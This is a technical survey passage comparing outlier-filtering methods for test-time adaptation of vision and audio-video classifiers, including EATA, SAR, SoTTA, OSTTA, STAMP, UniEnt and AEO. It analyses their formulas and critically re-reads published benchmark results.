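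EATA grew out of an experiment that tested which samples help entropy minimization. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted noisy ImageNet images by entropy, ran Tent on only part of them and measured accuracy on all of them. Low-entropy images helped the model most, and images with very high entropy lowered its accuracy. All the images belonged to known classes, so the experiment tested the effect of unreliable predictions, not outliers.

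EATA multiplies each sample's entropy by a weight:

S(x) = exp(E₀ − H(p)) if H(p) < E₀, and S(x) = 0 otherwise

The usual limit is E₀ = 0.4 ln C for C classes. Probability split evenly over k classes has entropy ln k, so the limit equals the entropy of an even split over C^0.4 classes.

| Classes | Entropy limit | Top probability needed to pass if the rest is spread evenly | Largest even split that passes |
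|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2 classes |
| 100 | 1.84 | 0.73 | 6 classes |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 15 classes |

An outlier passes EATA's filter if the model is confident about it or undecided between only a few classes. For example, an ImageNet model could divide its probability evenly among 15 dog breeds when shown an unfamiliar animal, and EATA would still use the image.

EATA's weight on a sample grows as the sample's entropy falls, up to 2.5 for ten classes and 15.8 for a thousand. Very confident outliers produce small gradients, which limits their effect on the update, but the weight partly offsets this. For ten classes, with the remaining probability spread evenly, the largest gradient that one outlier can produce on its highest logit is about 0.60 under EATA, compared with 0.64 under Tent.

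EATA also skips samples whose predictions are too similar to the running average of earlier predictions, mainly to save computation. In addition, it penalizes changes to parameters that are important on unshifted images, which slows the damage from any bad updates, including those on outliers.

SAR keeps the entropy limit but drops the weight. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* after studying how Tent collapses under heavy noise. A ResNet-50 ended up assigning every input to the same class, and the size of the gradient rose suddenly as the collapse began, then fell to almost zero. SAR filters inputs by entropy rather than directly by gradient size, because gradient sizes differ too much between models and corruptions for one cutoff to work, while entropy always lies between 0 and ln C for C classes.

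The entropy limit removes only some of the large gradients. For the others, SAR uses a sharpness-aware update:

1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy for the samples that passed.
2. Move the parameters a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, to Θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to Θ and take the descent step with the new gradient.

SAR favors regions where the entropy changes little when the parameters move, so a bad update does less harm. It also restores the source model's parameters if a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold, because a collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy.

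A confident outlier passes the entropy limit and contributes to both gradients. The sharpness-aware step may reduce the damage, but it treats the outlier the same way as an image from a known class, such as a car. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to SAR, reports that the entropy limit and the sharpness-aware step together kept adaptation stable, with a few exceptions on snow and frost. It tested conditions such as single-image batches and unbalanced classes, so its results provide little evidence about unknown classes.

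Some published results for these filters don't really test them. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C experiments, SAR has the same average accuracy (77.5%) and AUROC (74.0%) as BN Stats, which never updates the parameters. The likely reason is SAR's recovery rule, which restores the source parameters when average entropy falls below a threshold. Yu and colleagues set this threshold to 0.3, but a ten-class model can easily have a lower average entropy without having collapsed, so SAR probably kept restoring the source parameters. Their results without outliers fit this explanation. SAR and BN Stats have the same reported results on 11 of the 15 corruptions, and differ only on the four where BN Stats is least accurate and entropy is probably highest.

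EATA is also within 0.1 points of BN Stats in the experiments with outliers, possibly because of its redundancy test. Yu and colleagues skip a sample if its prediction's cosine similarity to the average prediction is 0.2 or more. If that average is uniform over ten classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√10, or about 0.32, so EATA would skip every sample. This explanation is less certain because EATA beat BN Stats by 3.6 points without outliers.

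### A memory of confident samples

SoTTA, by Gong and colleagues, stores a sample in a memory only if its top probability passes a threshold. It then updates the model on the stored samples, using a sharpness-aware step like SAR's. Yu and colleagues ran SoTTA with thresholds of 0.9 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C.

SoTTA balances its memory by predicted class, which can limit the influence of outliers that resemble one another. If the model labels most house numbers as the same class, they can fill only that class's share of the memory. But if few known-class samples are confidently assigned to a class, outliers with that predicted label can take the free places. A confident outlier therefore passes SoTTA's test as easily as EATA's, and once in the memory it can be used in several updates.

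In the CIFAR-10-C tests of Yu and colleagues, random patterns caused the kind of harm that a confidence test should prevent. With Noise outliers, SoTTA's AUROC was 51.7%, compared with 68.6% for BN Stats, although SoTTA's accuracy was almost five points higher.

SoTTA's results also differ between papers. On ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues measured 41.7% accuracy with Places365-C outliers, while Li and Shelhamer measured 3.9% with ImageNet-O-C. Outliers can't explain most of that gap, since Li and Shelhamer got only 6.8% without any. Their run never resets the model, which probably matters more. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four kinds of noisy stream and did not test changing conditions or streams in which similar images arrive together.

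### Comparing the adapted model with the source model

A fixed limit becomes easier to pass as the model adapts, because entropy minimization makes the model more confident overall. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried Tent with a confidence threshold of 0.9 and with EATA's entropy limit. Both filters kept most of the correctly classified samples, but also most of the misclassified ones.

Their own method, OSTTA, looks at the change in confidence. Let c be the class that the source model predicts for an image. OSTTA uses the image in the update only if

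p_c (adapted model) ≥ p_c (source model)

Suppose the source model labels a snowy car as a car with probability 0.6, and a garbage truck as road with probability 0.6. If the adapted model raises the first probability to 0.7 and lowers the second to 0.5, OSTTA keeps the car and drops the truck. The comparison requires an extra forward pass through the source model, which raised the time per step on CIFAR from 18 to 27 milliseconds.

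All the images share the same scales and shifts, so the gradients from other images can cancel an image's own. The model's confidence on that image can then fall, even though the update is meant to raise it. Lee and colleagues argue that correctly classified images dominate the combined update, and that the model therefore becomes less confident on an image whose gradient points in another direction.

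To test this, they compared the gradients of samples with the same predicted class. For samples predicted as "car", for example, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different real cars, and between the gradients of real cars and those of other objects misclassified as cars. The real cars had more similar gradients, even though the loss pushed every sample toward the same label. However, the comparison covered only known classes, so it shows that the gradients of misclassified known objects point in a different direction, but doesn't show that the gradients of outliers do too.

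The same limitation applies to the paper's most striking result. After Tent had run through CIFAR-10-C fifty times, the change in confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 89.42%, compared with 58.29% for the adapted model's confidence alone. These numbers measure how well each score detects mistakes on known classes, not how well it separates outliers from known-class samples.

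Lee and colleagues tested outliers separately, after fifty rounds of Tent. The change in confidence separated SVHN-C outliers from correctly classified samples with an AUROC of 83.50% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.17% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 56.26% and 62.79% for the energy score. These figures are not comparable with an ordinary AUROC, because they leave out the known-class samples that the model misclassified. The test also favors the change in confidence, because adapting on outliers for that many rounds had already ruined the model and its confidence.

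An outlier passes OSTTA's filter if adaptation makes the model more confident in the source model's label. This could easily happen with many similar outliers. If half the batch consists of images of house numbers, their gradients may point in similar directions and form a majority.

OSTTA's rule also drops some useful samples. If the source model labels a snowy car "road" with probability 0.5, and the adapted model correctly labels it "car" with probability 0.8, the probability of "road" has fallen to 0.2 or less. OSTTA leaves the image out because of this fall, even though the adapted model has corrected the mistake.

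Despite these weaknesses, the filter prevents collapse. After fifty rounds with outliers on CIFAR-10-C, it cut Tent's error from 85.22% to 15.77%, though BN Stats had 15.73% without any entropy step. On Mapillary, the last dataset in the road-scene experiment, a looser version of OSTTA that tolerates a drop in probability of up to 0.2 reached 43.42% intersection-over-union. This was almost five points better than using the true labels to remove outlier pixels. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that OSTTA can also remove misclassified pixels from known classes. TTN without an entropy step was still two points better than this version of OSTTA.

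### STAMP

STAMP combines several of these tests. For each batch, it goes through the following steps.

1. Make 16 augmented views of every image, for example by random cropping and flipping, and average the predicted probabilities. The average supplies the predicted class, and its entropy is the outlier score.
2. Reject an image for the update if the averaged prediction and the source model disagree about the class.
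3. Reject it if the entropy of the averaged prediction reaches a threshold.
4. Add the remaining images to a memory that holds 64. When the memory is full, first discard an image from the class that has appeared most often in recent updates.
5. Compute a weighted average of the entropies in the memory, giving more weight to images with lower entropy.
6. Take a sharpness-aware step, and shrink the step size along a cosine curve as the stream continues.

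Yu and colleagues dropped the agreement test on ImageNet-C because, with a thousand classes, it would have rejected too many images. Their entropy threshold is 0.25 ln C on CIFAR-10-C, 0.9 ln C on CIFAR-100-C and 0.8 ln C on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C threshold is loose enough to accept a prediction split evenly over 250 classes, so STAMP lets almost every image into its memory there.

This is less careless than it sounds, because of how the weights work. With H_i as the entropy of image i in the memory, the loss is

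L = Σ_i w_i H_i / Σ_j w_j, where w_i = exp(−H_i)

The gradient also flows through the weights, unlike in EATA. Differentiating with respect to one entropy gives

∂L/∂H_i = (w_i / Σ_j w_j)(1 − H_i + L)

The last factor is negative when H_i is greater than L + 1, so lowering the loss then means raising the entropy of the image. If the memory holds three images with entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0, L is 0.42 and the derivatives are 0.68, 0.38 and −0.05. The update makes the model more confident about the first two images and slightly less confident about the third.

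Yu and colleagues describe this effect, saying that outliers get low weights and their entropy rises as a result. The formula implies that the effect does not always occur. On CIFAR-10-C, the threshold is 0.58, so an image would normally enter the memory with too little entropy for the sign to change. An outlier that both models confidently assign to the same class passes every test and gets a high weight, which makes its prediction even more confident.

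The ablation on CIFAR-100-C with SVHN-C outliers shows how much each part contributes. All values are percentages.

| Parts in use | Accuracy | AUROC | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy minimization | 54.4 | 70.4 | 61.2 |
| Decaying step size | 58.9 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Sharpness-aware step | 56.4 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| Both of these | 59.2 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| Both, plus weighted entropy | 59.3 | 77.7 | 67.1 |
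| Both, plus memory | 61.5 | 75.1 | 67.6 |
| All parts | 63.7 | 82.1 | 71.7 |

The decaying step size raises accuracy but lowers AUROC. Without the memory, weighted entropy adds 6.9 points of AUROC but barely changes accuracy. Together, the memory and the weights add 4.5 points of accuracy and 11.3 points of AUROC to a model that already has both optimization changes. The optimization changes, which don't select samples, account for 3.2 of the 10.5 points gained in H-score.

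The table doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over 16 views. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10-C, Yu and colleagues found that averaging over views improves outlier detection. Any method could do this at prediction time, though it would require many more forward passes, so part of STAMP's lead over other methods may come from the averaging rather than its filter.

STAMP's H-score on ImageNet-C is 57.6% with Places365-C outliers and 56.2% with Textures-C outliers. The next-best methods are EATA with 56.0% and SAR with 54.0%. STAMP is no more accurate than EATA, as both reach 46.4% on Places365-C and they differ by 0.1 points on Textures-C. Its advantage is in AUROC, where it leads SAR by 4.4 and 4.9 points. STAMP used neither the agreement test nor a strict entropy limit in these runs, so the gain probably comes more from the weights and the averaged views than from keeping outliers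 out.

### How many outliers get through

In 2026, Li and Shelhamer checked the filters' decisions on CIFAR-10-C, with SVHN-C outliers making up half of every batch. They counted an outlier as correct if the filter rejected it. Known-class accuracy seems to count samples that the filter accepts and the model classifies correctly, since it equals ordinary accuracy for Tent, which accepts every sample.

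The last column below gives an estimated range for how many of the accepted samples are outliers, because the results don't show how many misclassified known-class samples each filter accepts. The low end applies if the filter accepts all of them, and the high end if it accepts none.

| Method | Known-class accuracy | Outliers rejected | Mixed accuracy | Outliers among accepted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
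| Tent | 85.26 | 0.00 | 42.63 | 50% |
| SAR, batch normalization | 81.94 | 8.96 | 45.45 | 49–53% |
| OSTTA | 51.98 | 52.61 | 52.30 | 41–48% |
| SoTTA | 61.39 | 68.02 | 64.71 | 30–34% |
| UniEnt | 68.50 | 77.04 | 72.77 | 21–25% |

SAR's filter accepts 91% of the outliers, so it barely changes their proportion among the samples used for the update. Entropy can separate outliers much better than this. The best threshold, chosen in hindsight, rejected 78.50% of them, though it also rejected more known-class samples. SAR's limit is too loose to detect outliers, but Niu and colleagues did not design it for that purpose.

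SAR's filter leaves nearly all the outliers in the update, but SAR still reaches an AUROC of 80.91% in these experiments, compared with 70.02% for Tent. Most of the difference must therefore come from the sharpness-aware step, the recovery rule or the learning rate.

Li and Shelhamer caution that SAR was meant for networks with group or layer normalization, which compute statistics from one image at a time. They audited its filter only with batch normalization so that every method used the same network. On ImageNet-C with 50% ImageNet-O-C outliers, SAR reached 26.3% accuracy and 41.1% AUROC in a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, and 30.2% and 51.7% in one with group normalization. A vision transformer with layer normalization reached 53.7% and 68.5%, but it is a different kind of network, so something other than the normalization layers could explain its higher scores.

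OSTTA does surprisingly badly given its AUROC of 83.50% in the earlier test, possibly because the runs were shorter. Lee and colleagues observed that, as adaptation continues, the model loses confidence on more samples, and its predictions are wrong for a growing share of them. They measured the AUROC after fifty rounds, while Li and Shelhamer restored the source model before each corruption, which gives the loss of confidence less time to become a useful signal. A filter that works only after long adaptation can't prevent damage from the first batches.

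SoTTA's mixed accuracy of 64.71% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Li and Shelhamer describe its filter as a threshold on the top probability, but when they searched for the best such threshold, they got only 56.74%. A fixed threshold can't beat the best one on the same predictions, so either the search skipped very high thresholds or the filter used different predictions from the final ones.

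UniEnt has the best filter in the audit, but about a quarter of the samples that pass it are still outliers. The filter compares each image with the known classes and fits a mixture model to the resulting scores.

### A filter that changes with the stream

UniEnt takes its scores from the frozen source model, which was never trained on the corruption. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports that this makes UniEnt reject too many known-class samples. On CIFAR-100-C with Textures-C, it treated more than half of them as outliers.

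The adapting model is a natural choice for filtering outliers because it has learned something about the current noise or fog. Lee, Lee and Lee tried this with the usual entropy limit of 0.4 ln C, lowering the entropy of samples below the limit and raising it for the others. The filter worked well for about 300 batches, or three corruptions, and then wrongly rejected more and more known-class samples.

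The cause is a feedback loop. If the model is uncertain about a blurred car, the filter flags it and the update makes the model even less certain. The next blurred car then gets a higher entropy and is more likely to be flagged. The loop depends on raising the entropy of flagged samples. A filter that only left them out, like SAR's, would lose some useful samples but wouldn't make the model less certain about them.

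A second model that changes more slowly breaks the loop. After every batch, its parameters become a weighted average of their current values (99.9%) and the adapting model's (0.1%), which makes it a moving average of the adapting model. A single bad update hardly affects it, but it reacts slowly to new conditions. In this experiment, each corruption lasts 100 batches, and when one ends, about 90% of the average still comes from parameters that predate it.

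Lee, Lee and Lee therefore use both models. The adapting model makes the main decision and the averaged model checks it.

| Entropy in the adapting model | Entropy in the averaged model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Any | Lower the entropy, with more weight if the averaged model is confident |
| At or above the limit | Below the limit | Leave the sample out |
| At or above the limit | At or above the limit | Raise the entropy |

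The rule in the middle row protects the blurred car if the averaged model still recognizes it. But an outlier that the model classifies confidently falls in the top row, and the update makes the model more confident about it. The averaged model can reduce the outlier's weight but can't reject it.

The method also combines the logits of the source, adapting and averaged models for the final prediction. The weights depend on confidence, but the setting that controls them keeps each between 0.27 and 0.40, so the result is close to an unweighted mean.

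The results for CIFAR-100-C with Textures-C come from a continual run with 50% outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 53.25 | 62.37 | 57.45 |
| Tent | 22.86 | 61.13 | 33.28 |
| STAMP | 54.32 | 39.79 | 45.93 |
| OSTTA | 59.57 | 66.43 | 62.81 |
| UniEnt+ | 56.58 | 74.55 | 64.33 |
| Lee, Lee and Lee | 62.81 | 94.54 | 75.48 |

The lead in AUROC over UniEnt+ is 20 points. STAMP's AUROC is worse than chance, in sharp contrast to its 2024 results. The comparison may not be fair to STAMP, because Lee, Lee and Lee use the energy score for every method, whereas STAMP was designed to use the entropy of its averaged views. STAMP's shrinking step size also suits a run that resets after each corruption, but this run never resets.

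In an ablation with SVHN-C outliers, filtering with the averaged model produced most of the improvement in H-score. The score was 31.77% with no filter, 39.91% with only the adapting model as a filter, 70.90% with only the averaged model, and 72.98% with both. Combining the three models' predictions raised it to 76.27%, entirely by improving accuracy, because the outlier score still came from the adapting model.

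The AUROC on Textures-C may be too optimistic. Textures has so few images that each would have to appear about 27 times over the whole run, and because the method raises the entropy of the images it flags, it could be learning to recognize these particular textures. Repetition can't explain everything, since the AUROC was 97.61% with SVHN-C outliers, which needn't repeat within a corruption. However, the same SVHN photographs may return under later corruptions.

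The advantage is much smaller on ImageNet-C. With Textures-C outliers, the method's H-score is 60.77%, compared with 59.76% for STAMP, the second-best method here.

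## Raising the entropy of suspected outliers

Leaving suspected outliers out of the loss stops them from affecting the shared parameters, but the model also learns nothing from them. The alternative is to raise their entropy while lowering the entropy of likely known-class samples. The model then becomes more confident about a snowy car and less confident about a garbage truck.

The idea comes from outlier exposure, in which developers show a classifier unrelated images during training and teach it to give them low-confidence predictions. Gao and colleagues name this work as an inspiration for UniEnt, which does something similar during deployment. Nobody has labeled the outliers at that stage, so the method has to estimate which images they are.

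Raising entropy instead of lowering it changes the sign of the gradient but not its size. The gradient is therefore still small when the model is nearly certain, so the prediction for an outlier classified with 99% confidence changes slowly at first, even though it most needs correcting.

### How UniEnt works

For each batch, UniEnt goes through the following steps.

1. Pass every image through the frozen source model and take its feature vector g(x), the input to the last layer.
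2. Compare g(x) with a prototype for each known class and keep the highest cosine similarity. The prototypes are the last layer's own weight vectors, so the method needs no training data.
3. Rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1 within the batch, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to them. The curve with the higher mean stands for the known classes.
4. Compute π(x), the probability that an image belongs to the higher curve. Images with π(x) of at least 0.5 form group K, and the others form group O.
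5. Update the scales and shifts of the adapting model.

With n_K and n_O as the sizes of the two groups, the loss is

L = (1/n_K) Σ_K H(p_i) − λ₁ (1/n_O) Σ_O H(p_i) − λ₂ H(p̄)

The first term makes the model more confident about group K, and the second makes it less confident about group O. In the third, p̄ is the average of all the predictions in the batch. Keeping its entropy high discourages the model from assigning every image to the same class.

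Because UniEnt averages over each group separately, a small group O has the same total weight as a large one. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2 and the filter flags 10 images in a batch of 200. Each flagged image then has almost four times the weight of an accepted one. If the filter flags 100 images, each has one-fifth the weight of an accepted one.

UniEnt+ replaces the hard split with the probabilities themselves. With B images in the batch, its loss can be rearranged as

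L = (1/B) Σ_i [π_i − λ₁(1 − π_i)] H(p_i) − λ₂ H(p̄)

The square brackets here are ordinary ones. The weight changes sign at π = λ₁/(1 + λ₁), which is one-sixth when λ₁ is 0.2, the value Gao and colleagues used with Tent on CIFAR-100-C. At that value, ignoring the third term, UniEnt+ slightly lowers the entropy of an image to which the mixture model assigns an 80% probability of being an outlier. It raises entropy only when that probability exceeds five-sixths, or about 83%.

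### How much each term contributes

Gao and colleagues added the parts to Tent one at a time. The results below are from a continual run on CIFAR-10-C with a 50% share of SVHN-C outliers.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.38 | 65.39 | 95.94 | 56.73 |
| With the filter alone | 85.04 | 81.80 | 68.89 | 73.57 |
| With the filter and raised entropy | 84.31 | 92.28 | 36.74 | 80.32 |

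The filter undoes most of the damage from Tent and brings AUROC to 1.4 points above BN Stats, the baseline without an entropy step. Raising the entropy of the flagged images increases AUROC by another 10.5 points and nearly halves the share of outliers accepted at the FPR95 threshold, but lowers accuracy by 0.7 points.

The row labeled "filter alone" probably also includes the batch-average term, because Zhao and colleagues report the same four figures for a loss that they define with that term. If so, the increase from 65.39% to 81.80% reflects both changes, and neither paper separates their effects.

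The batch-average term could well matter for detection. Suppose a two-class model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for each of two images. It can maximize the entropy of the average prediction either by switching one prediction to (0.1, 0.9), which keeps both confident, or by flattening both to (0.5, 0.5). In a batch that is half house numbers, flattening the predictions for house numbers may be the easier way to raise that entropy.

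The sensitivity tests on CIFAR-100-C fit this. With Tent as the base, raising λ₁ from 0.1 to 1.0 changed UniEnt's AUROC by less than one percentage point, from 89.11% to 89.95%. Raising λ₂ over the same range changed it much more.

| λ₂ | Tent with UniEnt: accuracy | AUROC | OSTTA with UniEnt: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.44 | 87.02 | 58.69 | 94.84 |
| 0.2 | 59.07 | 89.28 | 56.63 | 95.43 |
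| 0.5 | 58.09 | 92.87 | 49.85 | 93.77 |
| 1.0 | 56.62 | 94.53 | 43.89 | 91.19 |

With Tent, a larger weight lowers accuracy by 2.8 points and raises AUROC by 7.5 points. With OSTTA, accuracy falls by almost 15 points, and AUROC eventually falls too. At a weight of 1.0, the adapted model is less accurate than the source model, which reaches 53.25%. An operator who copied a good setting from one base method to the other could make the classifier much less accurate, and would have no labels with which to detect the drop.

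The filter's contribution also depends on the base method. EATA already leaves out high-entropy samples, and adding UniEnt's filter to it on CIFAR-10-C lowered AUROC slightly, from 84.32% to 82.94%. Raising the entropy of group O then increased AUROC to 97.15%, so that step accounts for the entire gain here.

The gains shrink on larger benchmarks. With Tent as the base and ImageNet-O-C as the outliers, UniEnt's AUROC is 63.92% on TinyImageNet-C and 56.33% on ImageNet-C, compared with 61.06% and 55.89% for BN Stats, which has no entropy step. In a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, UniEnt raises Tent's AUROC from 59.51% to 67.10% but lowers its accuracy from 62.85% to 58.81%. Adding UniEnt to EATA in the same network lowers accuracy by six points.

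UniEnt is much better at preventing collapse. After ten rounds of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, Tent's accuracy had fallen to 32.61%, while Tent with UniEnt was still at 84.07%, though its AUROC had fallen from 92.28% to 88.53%. On CIFAR-100-C, the AUROC of EATA with UniEnt rose from 93.42% after one round to 98.59% after ten. The SVHN images repeat over the ten rounds, so the model may have been learning to recognize those house numbers.

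### What a second group measured in 2026

Li and Shelhamer tested UniEnt again, with Tent as the base, and paired it with other outliers.

| Known classes | Outliers | Tent's AUROC | UniEnt's AUROC | UniEnt+'s AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | SVHN-C | 70.02 | 87.22 | 87.43 |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | 77.02 | 81.50 | 81.42 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet-O | 51.41 | 39.16 | 43.04 |

The value of 87.22% is five points below the original 92.28%, although both groups apparently used the same source model, outliers, outlier share and batch size. FPR95 differs more, at 61.34% compared with the original 36.74%. The most likely reason is that Li and Shelhamer reset the model before each corruption, so UniEnt has only about 100 batches to learn to make uncertain predictions on house numbers. Gao and colleagues adapted the model continually, so this learning carried over through all 15 corruptions,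 or about 1,500 batches. House numbers were the only outliers throughout, whereas the outliers in a real stream would usually be more varied.

With CIFAR-100-C as the outliers, UniEnt's lead over Tent in AUROC falls from 17 points to 4.5. It does worse on FPR95, accepting 79.39% of the outliers compared with 75.08% for Tent and 77.22% for the source model.

On ImageNet-R, UniEnt's AUROC is below chance and 12 points below that of Tent, which doesn't try to identify outliers. In this test only the outliers are ordinary photographs, like the training images, so they may well resemble some class prototype more than a cartoon of a familiar object does. If so, the mixture model's higher curve would contain mostly outliers, and UniEnt would raise the entropy of the cartoons and lower that of the outliers. This would explain an AUROC below 50%, but it is unconfirmed because Li and Shelhamer don't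 report the filter's decisions for this test. It also fits UniEnt+'s smaller drop, since soft weights reduce the effect of doubtful images.

Results were different on corrupted photographs. On ImageNet-C with 50% ImageNet-O-C outliers, UniEnt kept 35.5% accuracy in a continual run, while Tent dropped to 5.6%. UniEnt's AUROC for detecting outliers was 50.1%, no better than guessing, although the source model's was lower at 43.5%.

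### When the filter sends samples the wrong way

If UniEnt wrongly flags a blurred car as an outlier, it makes the model less certain about the car, and if it accepts an outlier, it makes the model more confident about it. In the audit of the filters, about a quarter of the samples UniEnt accepted were outliers, so both errors are common.

A short calculation shows how these errors limit the method. Let a be the share of outliers that the filter flags and b the share of known-class samples that it flags by mistake. In the UniEnt loss, a flagged image gets an upward push on its entropy with weight λ₁/n_O, and an accepted image gets a downward push with weight 1/n_K. The average push on an outlier minus the average push on a known-class sample is then

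(a − b) × (λ₁/n_O + 1/n_K)

The separating force is proportional to a − b. It disappears when the filter flags both groups equally often, and it reverses when the filter flags known-class samples more often than outliers, as may have happened on ImageNet-R. The calculation treats every image as equally easy to move and ignores the shared parameters, so it gives the direction of the effect but only a rough idea of its size.

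When the two groups are equally large, a − b equals twice the filter's accuracy, minus one. Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of a two-curve mixture model in sorting images on four benchmarks. The table lists these accuracies alongside the AUROC gains of UniEnt over BN Stats that Gao and colleagues reported.

| Benchmark | Images sorted correctly | a − b | UniEnt's AUROC gain over BN Stats |
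|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.73% | 49 points | 11.9 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 70.74% | 41 points | 16.8 points |
| TinyImageNet-C | 59.23% | 18 points | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet-C | 55.42% | 11 points | 0.4 points |

UniEnt gains a lot on the two benchmarks where the sorting works and very little on the other two. This suggests that its gains depend on the sorting, but the benchmarks also differ in their networks and outliers. The two papers may also use slightly different mixture models, because Zhao and colleagues describe UniEnt's filter as using energy scores, whereas Gao and colleagues use cosine similarity. The 55.42% accuracy on ImageNet-C isn't clearly better than random guessing, because it probably comes from only 240 images. All five detector accuracies that Zhao and colleagues give for that benchmark are whole multiples of 1/240.

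A stream without any outliers is the hardest case for this kind of filter, because every flagged image is a mistake. The mixture model always fits two curves, so it can still put the less typical known-class samples in group O. On CIFAR-10-C without outliers, Zhao and colleagues measured 85.85% accuracy for Tent, 83.26% with UniEnt and 83.93% with UniEnt+. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 45.93% to 44.48% with UniEnt and to 39.96% with UniEnt+. Li and Shelhamer found the same weakness on CIFAR-10-C, where UniEnt was less accurate without outliers (83.84%) than when house numbers filled half of every batch (84.65%), while Tent was more accurate without them.

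UniEnt filters with the frozen source model, so its filtering mistakes at least don't make later ones more likely, a problem Lee, Lee and Lee had when they filtered with the adapting model.

### AEO and the entropy gap

AEO applies the idea to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) first examined models without adapting them. Using recordings of cooking from three kitchens, they trained a model on one kitchen and tested it on another, with clips of unknown actions mixed in. For each pair of kitchens, they computed the entropy gap, which is the average entropy of the outliers minus that of the known-class samples. Pairs with a wider gap tended to have a lower FPR95.

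The correlation isn't surprising, since the outlier score is based on the top probability, which is closely related to entropy. The gap is also an imperfect target, because it compares average entropies, while detection depends on how individual samples rank. If every known-class sample has an entropy of 0.5 and every outlier has 0.6, the gap is only 0.1 but the separation is perfect. If half the outliers have 0.4 and the other half have 1.0, the gap doubles to 0.2 but AUROC drops to 50%.

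AEO has no separate filter. Its first component gives each sample a weight based on the model's own entropy. With H as the entropy divided by its maximum, log C, the weight and the loss are

W = tanh(β(H − α)) and L = −H × W

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The update raises the entropy when H is above α, which makes W positive, and lowers it when H is below α. In the action-recognition experiments, α is 0.8 and β is 4.

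| H | W | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.98 | Strongly lowers it |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | Strongly lowers it |
| 0.8 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | Weakly raises it |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | Moderately raises it |

With these settings, AEO treats a sample as an outlier only if the model's prediction has high entropy. With 100 classes, H is 0.8 when the probability is split evenly over 40 of them. If the model splits its prediction for an outlier among two or three plausible actions, H is well below 0.8, so AEO makes the model more confident in that prediction.

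The table assumes that the gradient treats W as a constant. This is consistent with how Dong and colleagues explain the weight, since they say that samples near α have almost no influence. If the gradient also flowed through W, the update would switch from lowering entropy to raising it at an H of about 0.53, and it would strongly raise the entropy of a sample at 0.8.

The second component uses the model's separate predictions from video and audio. It raises or lowers their entropy with the same weight W and adds a loss based on the distance between them, measured as the sum of the differences between their class probabilities. The update brings the two predictions together for likely known-class samples and drives them apart for suspected outliers, on the theory that disagreement leaves the combined prediction uncertain.

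For suspected outliers, raising the entropy of the video and audio predictions partly conflicts with increasing the distance between them. If both predictions are completely uncertain, they are identical and the distance is zero. The distance is greatest only when they favor entirely different classes. With eight actions, for example, the video prediction could be spread over four and the audio prediction over the other four, so neither would reach maximum entropy.

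The ablation suggests that raising the entropy of suspected outliers, the method's second component, matters little. On the kitchen recordings, the first component alone raised the source model's AUROC from 65.94% to 84.91%, and adding the second raised it to 85.58%. On two other datasets, the second component also added only about one point.

The table compares AEO with four alternatives on video and audio. READ, an earlier adaptation method for several input types, lowers entropy mainly on confident predictions. EPIC-Kitchens is the set of cooking recordings. HAC shows people, animals and cartoon characters performing seven actions, and Kinetics-100-C has 100 actions with corrupted video and sound. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

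| | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Kinetics-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 50.01 / 65.94 | 56.36 / 56.68 | 52.96 / 64.84 |
| Tent | 47.11 / 51.85 | 59.05 / 59.75 | 61.85 / 54.40 |
| UniEnt | 49.94 / 78.30 | 59.34 / 63.35 | 62.40 / 76.50 |
| READ | 51.28 / 69.86 | 58.78 / 66.04 | 64.52 / 80.80 |
| AEO | 50.93 / 85.58 | 59.53 / 72.50 | 63.88 / 82.22 |

AEO has the best AUROC on all three, and its accuracy is close to that of the other leading methods. On Kinetics-100-C, READ comes within 1.5 points of AEO's AUROC without raising the entropy of any samples, and is slightly more accurate. READ has a higher AUROC than AEO on the hardest corruption, Gaussian noise in both video and audio (69.41% against 67.34%). The source model classifies only 13.05% of those clips correctly, so high entropy there is weak evidence that an action is unknown.

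The choice of outliers may inflate the results of all these methods on the first dataset. Dong and colleagues use HAC clips as outliers for EPIC-Kitchens and kitchen clips as outliers for HAC. They removed overlapping actions such as opening a door, but the kitchen clips come from cameras worn by the cooks, while the HAC clips show animals and cartoons. A model can separate the two by the style of the footage without recognizing any action. A second task was to label a car's surroundings using a camera and a laser scanner, and the outliers were vehicles in the same scenes. AEO's improvements over the source model were smaller there. AUROC rose from 79.11% to 82.56% in the shift from day to night, and from 83.49% to 84.57% in the shift from the United States to Singapore.

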